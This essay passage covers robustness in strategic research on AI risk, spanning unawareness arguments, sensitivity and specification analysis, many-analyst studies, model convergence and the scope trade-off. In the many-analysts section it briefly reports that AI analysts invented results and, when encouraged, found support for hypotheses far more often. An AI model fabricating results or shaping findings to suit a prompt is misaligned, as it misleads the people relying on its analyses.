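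A common reply to the empirical premise is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni responds that not knowing their net direction doesn't make them exactly balanced. If you discovered a new way a plan could backfire, you would probably change your mind about what else you had missed. When a commenter asked why we can't simply correct our estimates in the direction such a discovery suggests, DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and it's unclear how to combine them.

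The premise also covers *every* pair of actions. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests starting with an idealised case, such as a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, and gradually adding uncertainty and ways for the choice to backfire. This might show where justified preferences become arbitrary, and whether that happens before the case resembles any real decision. Buhler doesn't identify a real pair of actions that we can compare, so the premise's breadth is a possible weakness, but there is not yet a counterexample.

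Other people accept that the argument might be right but see no reason to act on it. Their reasoning, as Crisford (2026) describes it in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, is that if we have no good reason to choose one action over another, we may as well assume the argument is wrong. A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary defended a similar view, pointing out that cluelessness never makes another action's expected consequences better than those of the action we already prefer.

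This works only if we have no other reasons for choosing. Suppose a campaigner is considering exaggerating a danger to get an AI law passed, and thinks the law's long-run benefits would outweigh the dishonesty. If nobody can justifiably compare the long-run effects, the dishonesty is still a reason not to exaggerate. So the argument from unawareness could be a crux for the campaigner.

The competition received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges saw some promise in the winning approaches, but their minds were "not significantly changed", and they didn't award an additional prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their verdict isn't strong evidence that the replies fail. His conclusion requires all three premises, and the claim that *no* two actions are comparable seems much harder to defend than the claim that many important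 ones aren't.

### Two ways for a good plan to backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, published *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). The paper credits Anni Leskelä with a distinction that is useful even to people who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion. A plan has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target that way without side effects that might outweigh the benefit. In both cases, the argument must not depend on factors unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered crucial considerations.

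A plan to prevent misaligned AI from taking over and colonising space might lack outcome robustness, because it's unclear whether colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by AI. "Human" and "AI" colonisation are broad categories, and they might differ in many ways, including how the colonisers treat alien civilisations.

The plan might also lack implementation robustness. Safety research could make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover, or it could lower that risk but make another cause of extinction more likely, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni warns that people often check only part of this. They may show that a takeover would be bad and assume that any safety project is good, or show that a project reduces the risk of takeover and forget its side effects.

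Strategic research often takes its goal as given, so a report on preventing AI takeover may leave outcome robustness to researchers who study values. It still has to cover implementation robustness, because its purpose is to determine whether the plan would work. This part of the problem is far easier to investigate than the value of distant civilisations, because researchers can interview the people who might become complacent.

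### Would more research find them?

When Rozendal and colleagues at Convergence Analysis called for more strategy research, a commenter agreed that earlier research of this kind had produced the case for reducing existential risk. But he thought researchers had already found nearly all the crucial considerations they could reliably find this way, though many more probably exist. He expected future progress to look less like Newton discovering the laws of mechanics and more like executives debating company strategy. He was pessimistic about outside researchers working out from their desks how to divide resources among existential risks.

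One author replied that strategy research can use data, and that outside researchers could usefully study smaller questions relevant to how resources are divided. The commenter said Convergence Analysis could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. That would be a fair test if both sides had agreed in advance on what counts as valuable.

DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness may be evidence that desk research can still find crucial considerations. Aldred calls it "the most crucial consideration since longtermism". But Bostrom's 2014 slides already listed "pessimistic metainduction", the idea that past mistakes are a reason to expect more, among the areas where crucial considerations might remain. DiGiovanni has developed the idea much further, and whether that counts as a new discovery is a matter of judgment.

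People also disagree about how often major reversals have happened. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, a questioner named Ben asks for a case in which people were confident that something was good and then became confident that it was bad, or the reverse. DiGiovanni had suggested early efforts to raise awareness of the risks from advanced AI, which presumably once seemed clearly good. Ben guesses that most people involved were never sure these efforts would do more good than harm. If he's right, later doubts about them were a much smaller change. Unpredictable bad consequences, such as those of rescuing a child who turns out to be Hitler, are a different problem because more thought wouldn't have helped.

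Crucial considerations are worth searching for only if they exist and people can find them, and even then the benefit depends on how many others remain. In the reversal model with p at 20%, finding the only missing consideration raises the chance of reaching the final verdict from 80% to 100%. If five are missing, finding one raises it only from 54% to 56%. Someone who thinks many remain therefore has good reason to be less confident, but only a weak reason to fund one more study.

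### What to do in the meantime

Bostrom recommends more analysis, partly to put together components that others have already found. He also advises against changing course completely each time a new argument appears, since another may soon weaken it. DiGiovanni suggests studying how well forecasting methods perform in fields that differ in how often crucial considerations have turned up. A method that still works where surprises are common would deserve more trust on questions about the far future.

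Another option is to avoid irreversible actions. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that an undiscovered problem would make its grants harmful, worth −1 per dollar rather than 1. Spending now is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per dollar. If the foundation waits five years and is sure to discover any such problem by then, it can keep its money if the problem is real, so waiting is worth 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67. If it has no chance of discovering the problem, waiting is worth only 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.50. Waiting is better only if the chance of discovering a real problem in time is above about 57%.

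People can also use simple rules, much as chess players judge a position by the pieces left on the board when they can't calculate further. Bostrom proposes maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. This is hard to apply to everyday choices, so he also looks for "signposts", which are changes that are easy to recognise and probably good or bad overall. He tentatively favours more international cooperation and slower progress in computer hardware, but isn't sure whether faster economic growth would be good. DiGiovanni objects that a rule's success in familiar situations doesn't show that it will work for the far future.

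People convinced that long-run effects are incomparable might set them aside by bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences they can judge. This may favour helping people alive today, but the answer can depend on how they group the consequences. In another essay that shared second prize, Impartial Partially (a pseudonym) proposes considering each person separately and ignoring those for whom we can't tell which option is better. DiGiovanni finds this approach more plausible after reading the essay, but doubts it will settle many real choices. Even a donation to fight malaria seems likely to help some people in the far future and harm others, and we can't tell how those effects balance out.

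## What robustness checks can and cannot show

A robustness check tests whether a conclusion holds when researchers change the input, model, method or analyst. They can only test it against alternatives they already know about. When a report calls its advice "robust", readers need to know which of these four things its author changed, because a conclusion can hold under thousands of changes of one kind and fail at the first change of another.

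| What changes | Example | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Investment growth of 1.2 or 1.6 instead of 1.4 | The formula |
| Specification (the choices that turn data into an estimate) | Which years to include | The data and the question |
| Analyst | Several teams work separately | The data and the question |
| Model | Different simplified accounts of the same process | Any assumption the models share |

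### Changing the inputs

Changing one input at a time misses cases where a conclusion is overturned only when several inputs change together, and the problem gets worse as inputs are added. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, explain this with a cube. Each point in the cube is a combination of three inputs, with the best guesses at the centre. If an analyst moves one input at a time, all the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube and doesn't reach the corners, where all three inputs are at their extremes. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

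Varying one input at a time does little harm if the model is linear, meaning that a change in one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only 7% clearly used a linear model. They judged that 42% had failed to explore combinations of inputs properly.

A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together. It can also divide up the variance of the result, a measure of how much the result varies, among the inputs. An input's share is

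Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

where y is the result, xᵢ is the input, E is an average over the other inputs and V is the variance.

The foundation with $10 million can calculate these shares from the 27 combinations it used to search for failures. Waiting is worth an average of 0.756 per dollar when the quality of later opportunities is 0.8, 0.945 when it is 1.0, and 1.134 when it is 1.2. The variance of these three averages is 0.0238, and the variance of all 27 results is 0.0439, so quality accounts for 54% of the variance. Growth accounts for 28%, the chance of being too late for 17%, and interactions for the remaining 1%, because the effect of each input depends on the others. Interactions can be much larger in other models, so analysts also use a total index, which adds an input's interactions to its own share. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*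 (2025) describes this index as a single-number summary of an input's contribution. For quality, it is 55%.

Accounting for a large share of the variance doesn't make an input a crux, for the same reason that having a large effect doesn't. Suppose the foundation knew its inputs much more precisely, with growth between 1.3 and 1.5, the chance of being too late between 38% and 42%, and quality between 0.95 and 1.05. If all values in these ranges were equally likely, growth would account for nearly 60% of the variance. But waiting would be worth at most 1.5 × 0.62 × 1.05 ≈ 0.98, so spending now would always be better.

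A global analysis also helps people find errors in their model. Saltelli and colleagues write that people rarely run one without finding some, since unusual combinations of inputs tend to expose them.

### Changing the specification

Economists usually have to choose which variables to include in an analysis, and the result may depend on that choice. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that his colleagues fitted perhaps thousands of statistical models and reported the ones they liked. He called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it, and wanted researchers to report which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

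Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. An analysis of data from 44 US states in 1950, using all the available variables, suggested that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. (The standard error measures how far off an estimate is likely to be because of chance variation in the data.) Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables mattered. Each had to keep the variables they considered important, but could drop or combine the others in any way. He calculated the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could obtain, a method known as extreme bounds analysis.

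| Variables the researcher insists on keeping | Fewest murders prevented per execution | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Probability of execution | −1.9 | 28.7 |
| Economic conditions | −12.4 | 25.6 |
| Economic and social conditions | −4.1 | 17.3 |

A negative number means that executions appear to cause murders. The first two researchers could report that the deterrent effect held under every change they were willing to consider, but the other three couldn't. Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe.

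He also admitted ignoring the important possibility that states with many murders adopted the death penalty because of them. None of the five ranges allows for this, not even the narrow one in the second row. Leamer used the word "horizon" for the limit of what an analysis considers, and he knew of no formal way to find out what "inferential monsters" lay beyond it. His only suggestion was to study anomalies in the data.

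*The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) credits better research design with much of the progress since Leamer's critique. Strategic researchers can use the results of well-designed studies, but they can rarely run an experiment on their own question.

Extreme bounds include only the two ends of the range of results. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve charts these results from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applies this method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously.

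"Specification Curve Analysis" identifies five choices in a study of whether hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name. Combining the reasonable options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. Almost any single change to the original analysis made the effect non-significant.

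All 1,728 results come from the same storms, so counting the significant ones isn't a proper test. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and rerun all the specifications. Repeating this many times shows what the curve would look like if names had no effect.

A specification counts as reasonable only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't nearly duplicate another. Researchers can disagree about which specifications qualify, as critics of the hurricane study did when they argued about whether to account for property damage. A specification curve can't settle such arguments, but it can show whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have only reported different ones.

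The foundation's formula also rests on a choice of this kind, which is to give no value to money that arrives too late. Suppose the foundation could give that money to another cause, where each dollar would do 30% as much good as an AI safety grant does today. Waiting would then be worth 1.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 1.01, and the recommendation would flip. Changing the three inputs would not have revealed that the recommendation depends on this choice.

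### Changing the analyst

People may make different choices when analysing the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In a later study, 73 teams analysed a single question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied substantially.

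Studies like these take months or years to organise, so Bertran and colleagues used AI models as the analysts. They ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, specifying in advance what each analysis had to estimate. Another AI model checked the work and rejected a third of it for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still disagreed. For example, some found that people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology, while others found the opposite.

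The instructions mattered too. Telling the models that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. But models encouraged to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than models told that the hypothesis was implausible. Checking the work narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Newer models may respond differently, but someone could easily commission fifty AI analyses of a strategic question and publish the most convenient one. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their exact prompts and report the whole range of results.

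They also gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the red card study and let them fill in the details. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unwritten details made little difference. Someone writing a strategic report could try something similar by giving a colleague the list of assumptions without the conclusion. If the colleague recommends something else, the report probably relies on an assumption that isn't on the list.

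Agreement among analysts is easy to overrate. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, point out that more analysts don't add more data. Suppose each of K teams reports a standard error of 0.15, and differences in their methods add variation with a standard deviation of 0.10. The usual way of combining studies treats each as having its own data:

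√((0.15² + 0.10²) / K)

With 25 teams this gives 0.036, and with enough teams it approaches zero. Since they all used the same data, the correct formula is

√(0.15² + 0.10² / K)

which gives 0.151 with 25 teams and can never fall below 0.15. More teams can average out differences in method, but not the luck involved in which data they were given.

Leamer makes a similar point about a roomful of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Three more roomfuls would halve the apparent error, but a micrometer would give a more accurate answer. Similarly, a foundation that asked twenty analysts to read the same three reports about AI timelines might learn more from a fourth report.

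### Agreement among models

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are models of animal populations, which are all partly false because they simplify. He argued that if models with different simplifications and a common biological assumption lead to similar results, those results don't depend on the details of any one model.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and other ways of finding things out. According to Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, Wimsatt calls something robust if people can detect or derive it in a variety of *independent* ways. The chance that every method is wrong should then fall as the number of methods grows, as it does with independent arguments.

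Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may give the same result because of something they have in common, rather than because of how the world is. Suppose one model of a proposed AI law assumes that companies compare fines with profits, another that they copy their competitors, and a third that they protect their reputations. All three predict that the law would make AI safer, but they also all assume the companies would stay in the country.

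Suppose all the models assume that the companies would stay, and this assumption is 70% likely to be true. The models' agreement doesn't make it more likely, because they would have agreed even if it were false. Suppose also that the law would have a 20% chance of working if the companies left. Even a reader who considers the models perfect in every other respect can be at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% confident that the law would work. Adding three hundred more models with the same assumption wouldn't raise this limit.

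Levins restated his argument the same year. He wrote that if the varying parts of the models cover the plausible range, their shared result depends on the part that stays constant. That result is strongly supported only if people are also confident in that part. This claim is more modest but quite practical. When the three models agree, a critic of the AI law can stop arguing about fines and reputations and find out whether the companies would leave.

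In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) is more sceptical. He imagines three people in the 16th century who all believe that the sun goes around the Earth. One trusts the Church, another has found Copernicus unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy. None has influenced the others, but they are all wrong.

In another of Hudson's examples, ten witnesses report the same six characters on a car's number plate. They almost certainly didn't all guess, but the driver may have fitted a trick plate that hides the real number. Hudson concludes that agreement has no special value as evidence. That seems too strong, since the witnesses' agreement rules out guesswork and most individual mistakes, though not a mistake that would have affected every witness in the same way.

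### A ranking that holds for every value

Sometimes a researcher can prove that an input doesn't matter without testing any values. Toby Ord (2024), in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, gives an example about discounting, which means counting a benefit for less because it comes later. Philosophers mostly reject this, while economists often use a rate of about 1% a year. At that rate, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts for a billion years matters less than one year of the same damage today.

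Ord considers a technology that would permanently improve everyone's life if humanity survived its development. Let V be the value of the future without it:

V = ∫ d · n · u dτ

At each time τ, d is the weight given to that time, n is the number of people and u is each person's wellbeing. Suppose the technology would multiply wellbeing by m at every future time. The argument then has three steps:

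1. If humanity survives, the future is worth mV, because m multiplies everything inside the integral.
2. If the chance of survival is s and extinction is worth 0, developing the technology has an expected value of smV.
3. Developing it is better than never doing so if smV is greater than V. As long as V is positive, this means that s must be greater than 1/m.

The discount weights and the population no longer affect the result. People who disagree completely about them but accept the rest of the model should still agree that doubling everyone's wellbeing justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. A tenfold improvement would justify a risk of up to 90%, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting".

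The result is robust to discounting only because Ord assumes that the technology improves wellbeing by the same factor at all times, without changing population size or later extinction risk. The model also compares developing the technology with *never* developing it. Ord notes that developing it more slowly might be safer, and that how long a delay is worth accepting depends on discounting again.

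The foundation can use the same reasoning. It doesn't know how much good a dollar of AI safety research does, so call this amount q. Spending now is worth q per dollar and waiting is worth 0.84q, so spending now is better for any positive q, and the foundation doesn't need to estimate q to choose. But if AI safety grants did more harm than good, q would be negative and waiting would be better.

### What the foundation can't find by varying its inputs

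Suppose the foundation uses the narrow ranges from earlier, in which waiting is never worth more than 0.98. It could test a million combinations of growth, timing and quality, and spending now would win every time. It might reasonably call this a very robust result.

But if the foundation's grants draw researchers away from other useful projects, as considered earlier, spending now is worth only 0.80 per dollar and the recommendation was wrong. None of the million tests could have shown this, because all three inputs affect only the value of waiting, and the formula fixed the value of spending now at 1.

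The wider ranges are falsely reassuring in the same way. Spending now is better in 17 of the foundation's 27 combinations, but in only 7 when the side effect is included. A finer grid would show the original formula's results in more detail but would still leave out the side effect.

The foundation could add a term for an unspecified side effect, but the term's threshold wouldn't show whether such an effect exists. To find that out, someone has to think of a specific effect or ask the people who run the other projects.

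### Ranges that make everything look fragile

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and set the ranges too wide. Suppose the foundation lets growth vary from 1 to 10, the chance of being too late from 5% to 95%, and quality from 0.5 to 2. Waiting could then be worth anything from 0.025 to 19 per dollar, and the foundation would call its recommendation fragile even if its best estimate for waiting were only 0.30.

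*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* raises a similar objection to Leamer's method, arguing that extreme bounds are as arbitrary as the selective reporting they were meant to replace. Other critics showed that the method could make even basic economic theory, such as the laws of demand, look fragile. The bounds give the strangest permitted combination of variables as much prominence as the most sensible one. If three independent inputs each have a 10% chance of being near the end of the range that favours waiting, there is only a one in a thousand chance that all three will be.

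People may also have motives for choosing particular input ranges. Saltelli and colleagues write that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter regulators, while regulators tend to understate it. Modellers may narrow their ranges because a client doesn't want to hear that a project could bring either large gains or large losses.

It therefore helps to choose the ranges before calculating any results, and to give a reason for each one. Past returns can supply the range for growth. The foundation could ask several experienced grantmakers, including some who disagree with its plan, to estimate the quality of later opportunities, and use the range of their answers. Leamer advises researchers to anticipate their readers' opinions and to recommend their own. The foundation could do both by reporting one set of results for the range it believes and another for a range wide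 enough to include its critics' estimates.

Alternatively, it could start from its best guesses and find how far they must all shift in favour of waiting to change the recommendation. Raising growth, the chance of arriving in time and the quality of later opportunities by only 6% each would be enough, since 0.84 × 1.06³ ≈ 1.00. Growth would then be 1.48, the chance of being too late 36%, and quality 1.06. Readers can judge whether errors of that size are plausible. In this case they clearly are, so the recommendation is fragile. If each estimate had to be wrong by 50%, readers could worry much less about these three inputs and more about what the formula leaves out.

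### Reporting a check

A sentence such as "our conclusion is robust to a wide range of assumptions" is almost useless to a reader. A report should say what its author varied, how far, and what stayed fixed. The foundation could write:

> We tested growth from 1.2 to 1.6, a chance of being too late from 25% to 40%, and later opportunities from 0.8 to 1.2 times as good as today's. Spending now was better in 17 of 27 combinations. Waiting was usually better when later opportunities were 1.2 times as good. We did not vary the value of spending now. We assumed that grantees could use all the money this year, that no other donor would pay for the same projects, that money arriving too late would be worthless, and that we had to spend either all of it now or none of it.

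The foundation should add that 17 out of 27 doesn't mean there is a 63% probability that spending now is better, because it chose the combinations for convenience and didn't estimate how likely each one was. If it had consulted several analysts or models, it would also need to report how many, including any whose answers it didn't use, and which sources and assumptions they shared.

Publishing the list of fixed assumptions may be embarrassing because it makes the analysis look less thorough, but it lets a reader who knows another donor's plans see where the foundation's advice might fail. That reader could then tell the staff before they spend the money.

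## The trade-off between robustness and scope

When the foundation reported its tests, it listed what it had held fixed, including other donors' plans and the choice between spending everything now and spending nothing. Investigating these too would widen the scope of its question (the options, time span, outcomes and values it covers) but make a robust answer harder to reach.

### Why wide questions are harder

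Anyone who adds a factor has to check it alongside all the others. With n factors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if each factor has two possible values, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values.

| Factors | Pairs | Combinations, two values each | Combinations, three values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 15 | 105 | 32,768 | 14,348,907 |

A person who spent a minute on each could judge the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no factors in about half an hour. The 32,768 combinations of 15 factors would take almost 23 days without a break. A computer could be much faster, but it would need a model that gives an answer for every combination, and nobody has a good one for most strategic questions.

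If the analyst knows whether each factor helps or hurts the recommendation, they can set every factor to its least favourable realistic value and run one test instead of testing every combination. If the recommendation still holds, no combination of realistic values can reverse it. This is how the foundation knew that, with its narrow ranges, waiting could never be worth more than 0.98. But with 15 uncertain factors, few recommendations would hold in the worst case. People may also disagree about whether a factor helps or hurts. Publicity about the dangers of AI, for instance, might lead to sensible laws or encourage governments to race to develop it.

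A wide question also gives the conclusion more ways to fail, just as each extra condition lowered the AI law's chance of success.

Modellers often add detail hoping for a more precise answer. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) tested this on more than two million artificial models. The results tended to become more uncertain as the models gained factors and interactions between them, although some larger models were no more uncertain than smaller ones. The researchers also note that about 20% of a model's inputs typically account for about 80% of the effects. An analyst with 15 factors may therefore need to study only three closely, after finding out which three matter most.

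Puy and colleagues use a model of radioactive material leaking from a waste repository as one example. The material passes through a buffer and then the ground before people drink it in water from a well or stream. Only two inputs matter much at the buffer stage, compared with five in the ground and six by the time the material reaches people. The largest increase in uncertainty comes when the material leaves the buffer. They therefore suggest that regulators limit how much radioactivity leaves the buffer, rather than the dose people receive.

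### What narrowing leaves out

Regulators can check a limit on leakage more easily than a limit on dose, but people care about leakage because of the dose. Someone still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and that depends partly on what happens in the ground. Uncertainty about the ground is no longer in the calculation, but it still affects the choice of limit.

The foundation could similarly narrow its question to whether investing its $10 million for five years would leave it with more money. Growth is then the only crux, and the answer is yes whenever g is above 1. The advisers' range for g is 1.2 to 1.6, so the answer looks extremely robust.

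The financial answer is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the board should wait. A board member who took it as a reason to wait would be assuming that the money can't come too late and that later opportunities will be as good as today's. In the original formula, this means setting t to 0 and k to 1, which raises the value of waiting from 0.84 to 1.4 per dollar. The board would then choose to wait, which the fuller analysis rejects.

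*Models of Diabrotica Populations*, a review of research on a group of beetles, cites a remark by the modeller Onstad that every model of the same system has the same total number of assumptions, stated and unstated. A model that counts males and females separately needs explicit assumptions about each sex. A model that tracks only gene frequencies also depends on assumptions about the sexes, but they are left unstated. It's hard to see how anyone could count unstated assumptions, so the remark is more useful as a warning about them than as a literal rule.

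Sometimes one missing term is enough to reverse a result. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gives an example based on a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can grow and K is how many animals the environment can support. The equation implies that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, because r also determines how fast a population crashes when it exceeds K. But if predators eat a constant share p of the population, which adds the term −px, and K is constant, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is high. Levins calls the original result fragile and says biologists can't assert it as a fact.

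### Generality, realism and precision

In the same paper, Levins explains why biologists don't put everything into one model. He estimates that this might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and even a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to people. Biologists therefore have to simplify. They would like a model to be general, realistic and precise, but they can't maximise all three, so they give up some of one to get more of the others.

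| What they give up | In population biology | A strategic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A detailed model of one fish population over a short period | A detailed study of one AI law in one country |
| Realism | Simple predator–prey equations that ignore time lags | The foundation's formula |
| Precision | A graph showing only whether one thing rises with another | "More international cooperation is probably good" |

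Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that a model can sometimes improve in all three ways at once. For example, the equation dN/dt = rN describes a population that grows without limit. Adding a term, αN², allows for crowding, and setting α to 0 gives back the original equation. The new equation therefore seems at least as good in all three ways.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) agreed that a poor model can improve in every way. He claimed only that, beyond some point, improving one quality worsens another. Otherwise, he asked, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" He also argued that an extra term takes work even if it can be zero, because someone has to look for the factor and think about it, as the foundation would with a term for side effects.

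Some later scholars treat the trade-off as a practical one. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, reads Levins as saying that a model that maximized all three qualities would be unmanageable, not that the qualities contradict each other. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh likewise argues that the limits come from people's cognitive abilities and mathematical tools as well as from the models.

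This practical version applies well to strategic research, where researchers have limited time and readers can follow only so much. It implies that the limit can move. Better tools, more researchers, or more work on a hasty analysis could make the analysis both wider and more robust. For example, when the foundation allowed for limits on its grantees' hiring, it found a better option, spending half now, that its narrower question had excluded. The trade-off therefore doesn't justify leaving out a factor that an author could have found in an afternoon.

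The analogy is also weaker because scope isn't quite the same as generality. A general model in biology applies to many species, whereas a wide strategic question usually covers many factors in one case, such as the transition to advanced AI, which humanity will probably go through only once.

Biologists can also test their models. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (Rice, 2025) argues that scientists want models they can build from and test against available data, and that also apply widely, but that progress towards one aim tends to make the other harder. This trade-off is probably the more serious problem for strategists. They can check a claim about how companies responded to last year's AI law, but not yet a claim about how companies with superintelligence would respond to any law.

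### Two ways of working

Strategic researchers disagree about whether to tackle a large question directly or settle smaller ones first. Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky have argued for more of the direct approach. Muehlhauser calls a report a "worldview investigation" if it gives a tentative best guess, preferably a number, for a question such as how hard it will be to align AI, or if it examines one consideration likely to change that guess. He advises researchers to be bold, share rough drafts early, and give a number even though they will have to revise it.

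Karnofsky thinks a researcher who aims straight at the main question is better at skipping side questions that wouldn't affect the answer. That answer can greatly affect what people do. For example, if alignment is very hard, he would want funders to spread the arguments that it is and push for international coordination. If it isn't, they could help the most responsible developers move faster. He considers narrower work reasonable too, especially as practice, but argues that a rough report on the whole question shows other people where narrower studies would fit.

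A University of Chicago team describes a narrower study in an article for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The team asked whether the best improvements in algorithms need a lot of computing power to develop, a crux in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. They reviewed past research and ran small tests, and found that the largest improvements had needed a lot of computing power, which makes this kind of rapid self-improvement less likely. People can check and reuse this result whatever they think about the wider debate.

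Narrow questions can be hard to settle too. For example, the question of how fast algorithms are improving is still too broad to have one answer. An influential paper found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Part of the difference may be that the newer estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training, while the older one focuses on the initial training.

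The best-known direct attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to forecast when AI would match human abilities. It compared the computing power that such AI might need with how fast computing power and algorithms were improving, and its forecast centred on the 2050s. Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the report's structure held up well but that one input was badly wrong. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had said that she spent the least time on this part, and she had based it mainly on one paper about image recognition.

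Cotra's model and a later extension of it projected that the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to more than 200-fold. With the newer figures, the extended model's forecast moves from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can check either date yet, but the growth figures alone show how much the forecasts depended on one number. By contrast, Cotra's strangest assumptions, about how much computing power such AI would need, mattered little. Replacing the full set with the most plausible one hardly changes her forecast.

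This is only one prominent report, but it suggests that the two approaches work best when the rough model comes first. Nobody would have known how much the speed of algorithmic progress mattered to the date without that model, which only narrower studies could then correct. A researcher could spend the first few weeks on a crude answer to the whole question, then use it to choose which narrow questions to study.

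### Ways to ease the trade-off

An author can account for an unsettled factor by making the conclusion conditional on it. Levins describes claims that hold "if nothing else interferes", which a scientist can then combine with an argument that nothing else does. The foundation could say, "Spend now, unless another donor is about to pay for the same projects." This is more robust than "Spend now", and the staff can see from it that they need to ask other donors about their plans.

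Conditions are useful only if there are few of them and readers can find out whether they hold. Separate advice for every combination of 15 yes-or-no conditions would require 32,768 entries. An author should save conditions for factors that are likely to vary and would change the advice.

Researchers can also decide where to spend their effort by estimating the value of information, which would probably have led Cotra to re-examine algorithmic progress. Alexander notes that she did discuss which inputs mattered most and let readers change them. But Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she had given key inputs single values rather than ranges, which made the model's results look too certain. Setting a few rough ranges at the start can prevent this mistake, but it can't show the value of studying a factor nobody has listed.

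The same idea can help a whole field divide its work among questions. Suppose that doubling the work done on a question halves the value of the next hour spent on it. The commenter who objected to leaving so many questions for future AI calculated that a question such AI has a 50% chance of answering should still get half as much work as an equally important one that can't be postponed.

Different people could also study different parts. Levins thought that a good theory of a complex system is usually a cluster of models, in which one model takes a quantity as given and another explains it. The foundation's k already works this way, because it summarises everything that affects the quality of later grants. One team could use k in the formula while another studied the supply of good researchers. But the summary loses information, since someone told only that k is 1.0 can't tell whether good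 projects and donors are both scarce or both plentiful.

Dividing the work can produce a wrong answer even if every team does its part correctly. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly:

| | Growth (g) | Chance of being too late (t) | Value of waiting, with k at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

Waiting is worth 0.83 on average, so the foundation should spend now. But suppose the finance team reports average growth of 2.7, and the AI team reports an average chance of 0.5 that the money will arrive too late. Someone who combines the two reports gets 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35 and recommends waiting. Both averages are right, but the investments do best in the cases where the money is likely to arrive too late. Teams need to agree on such shared factors before they divide the question.

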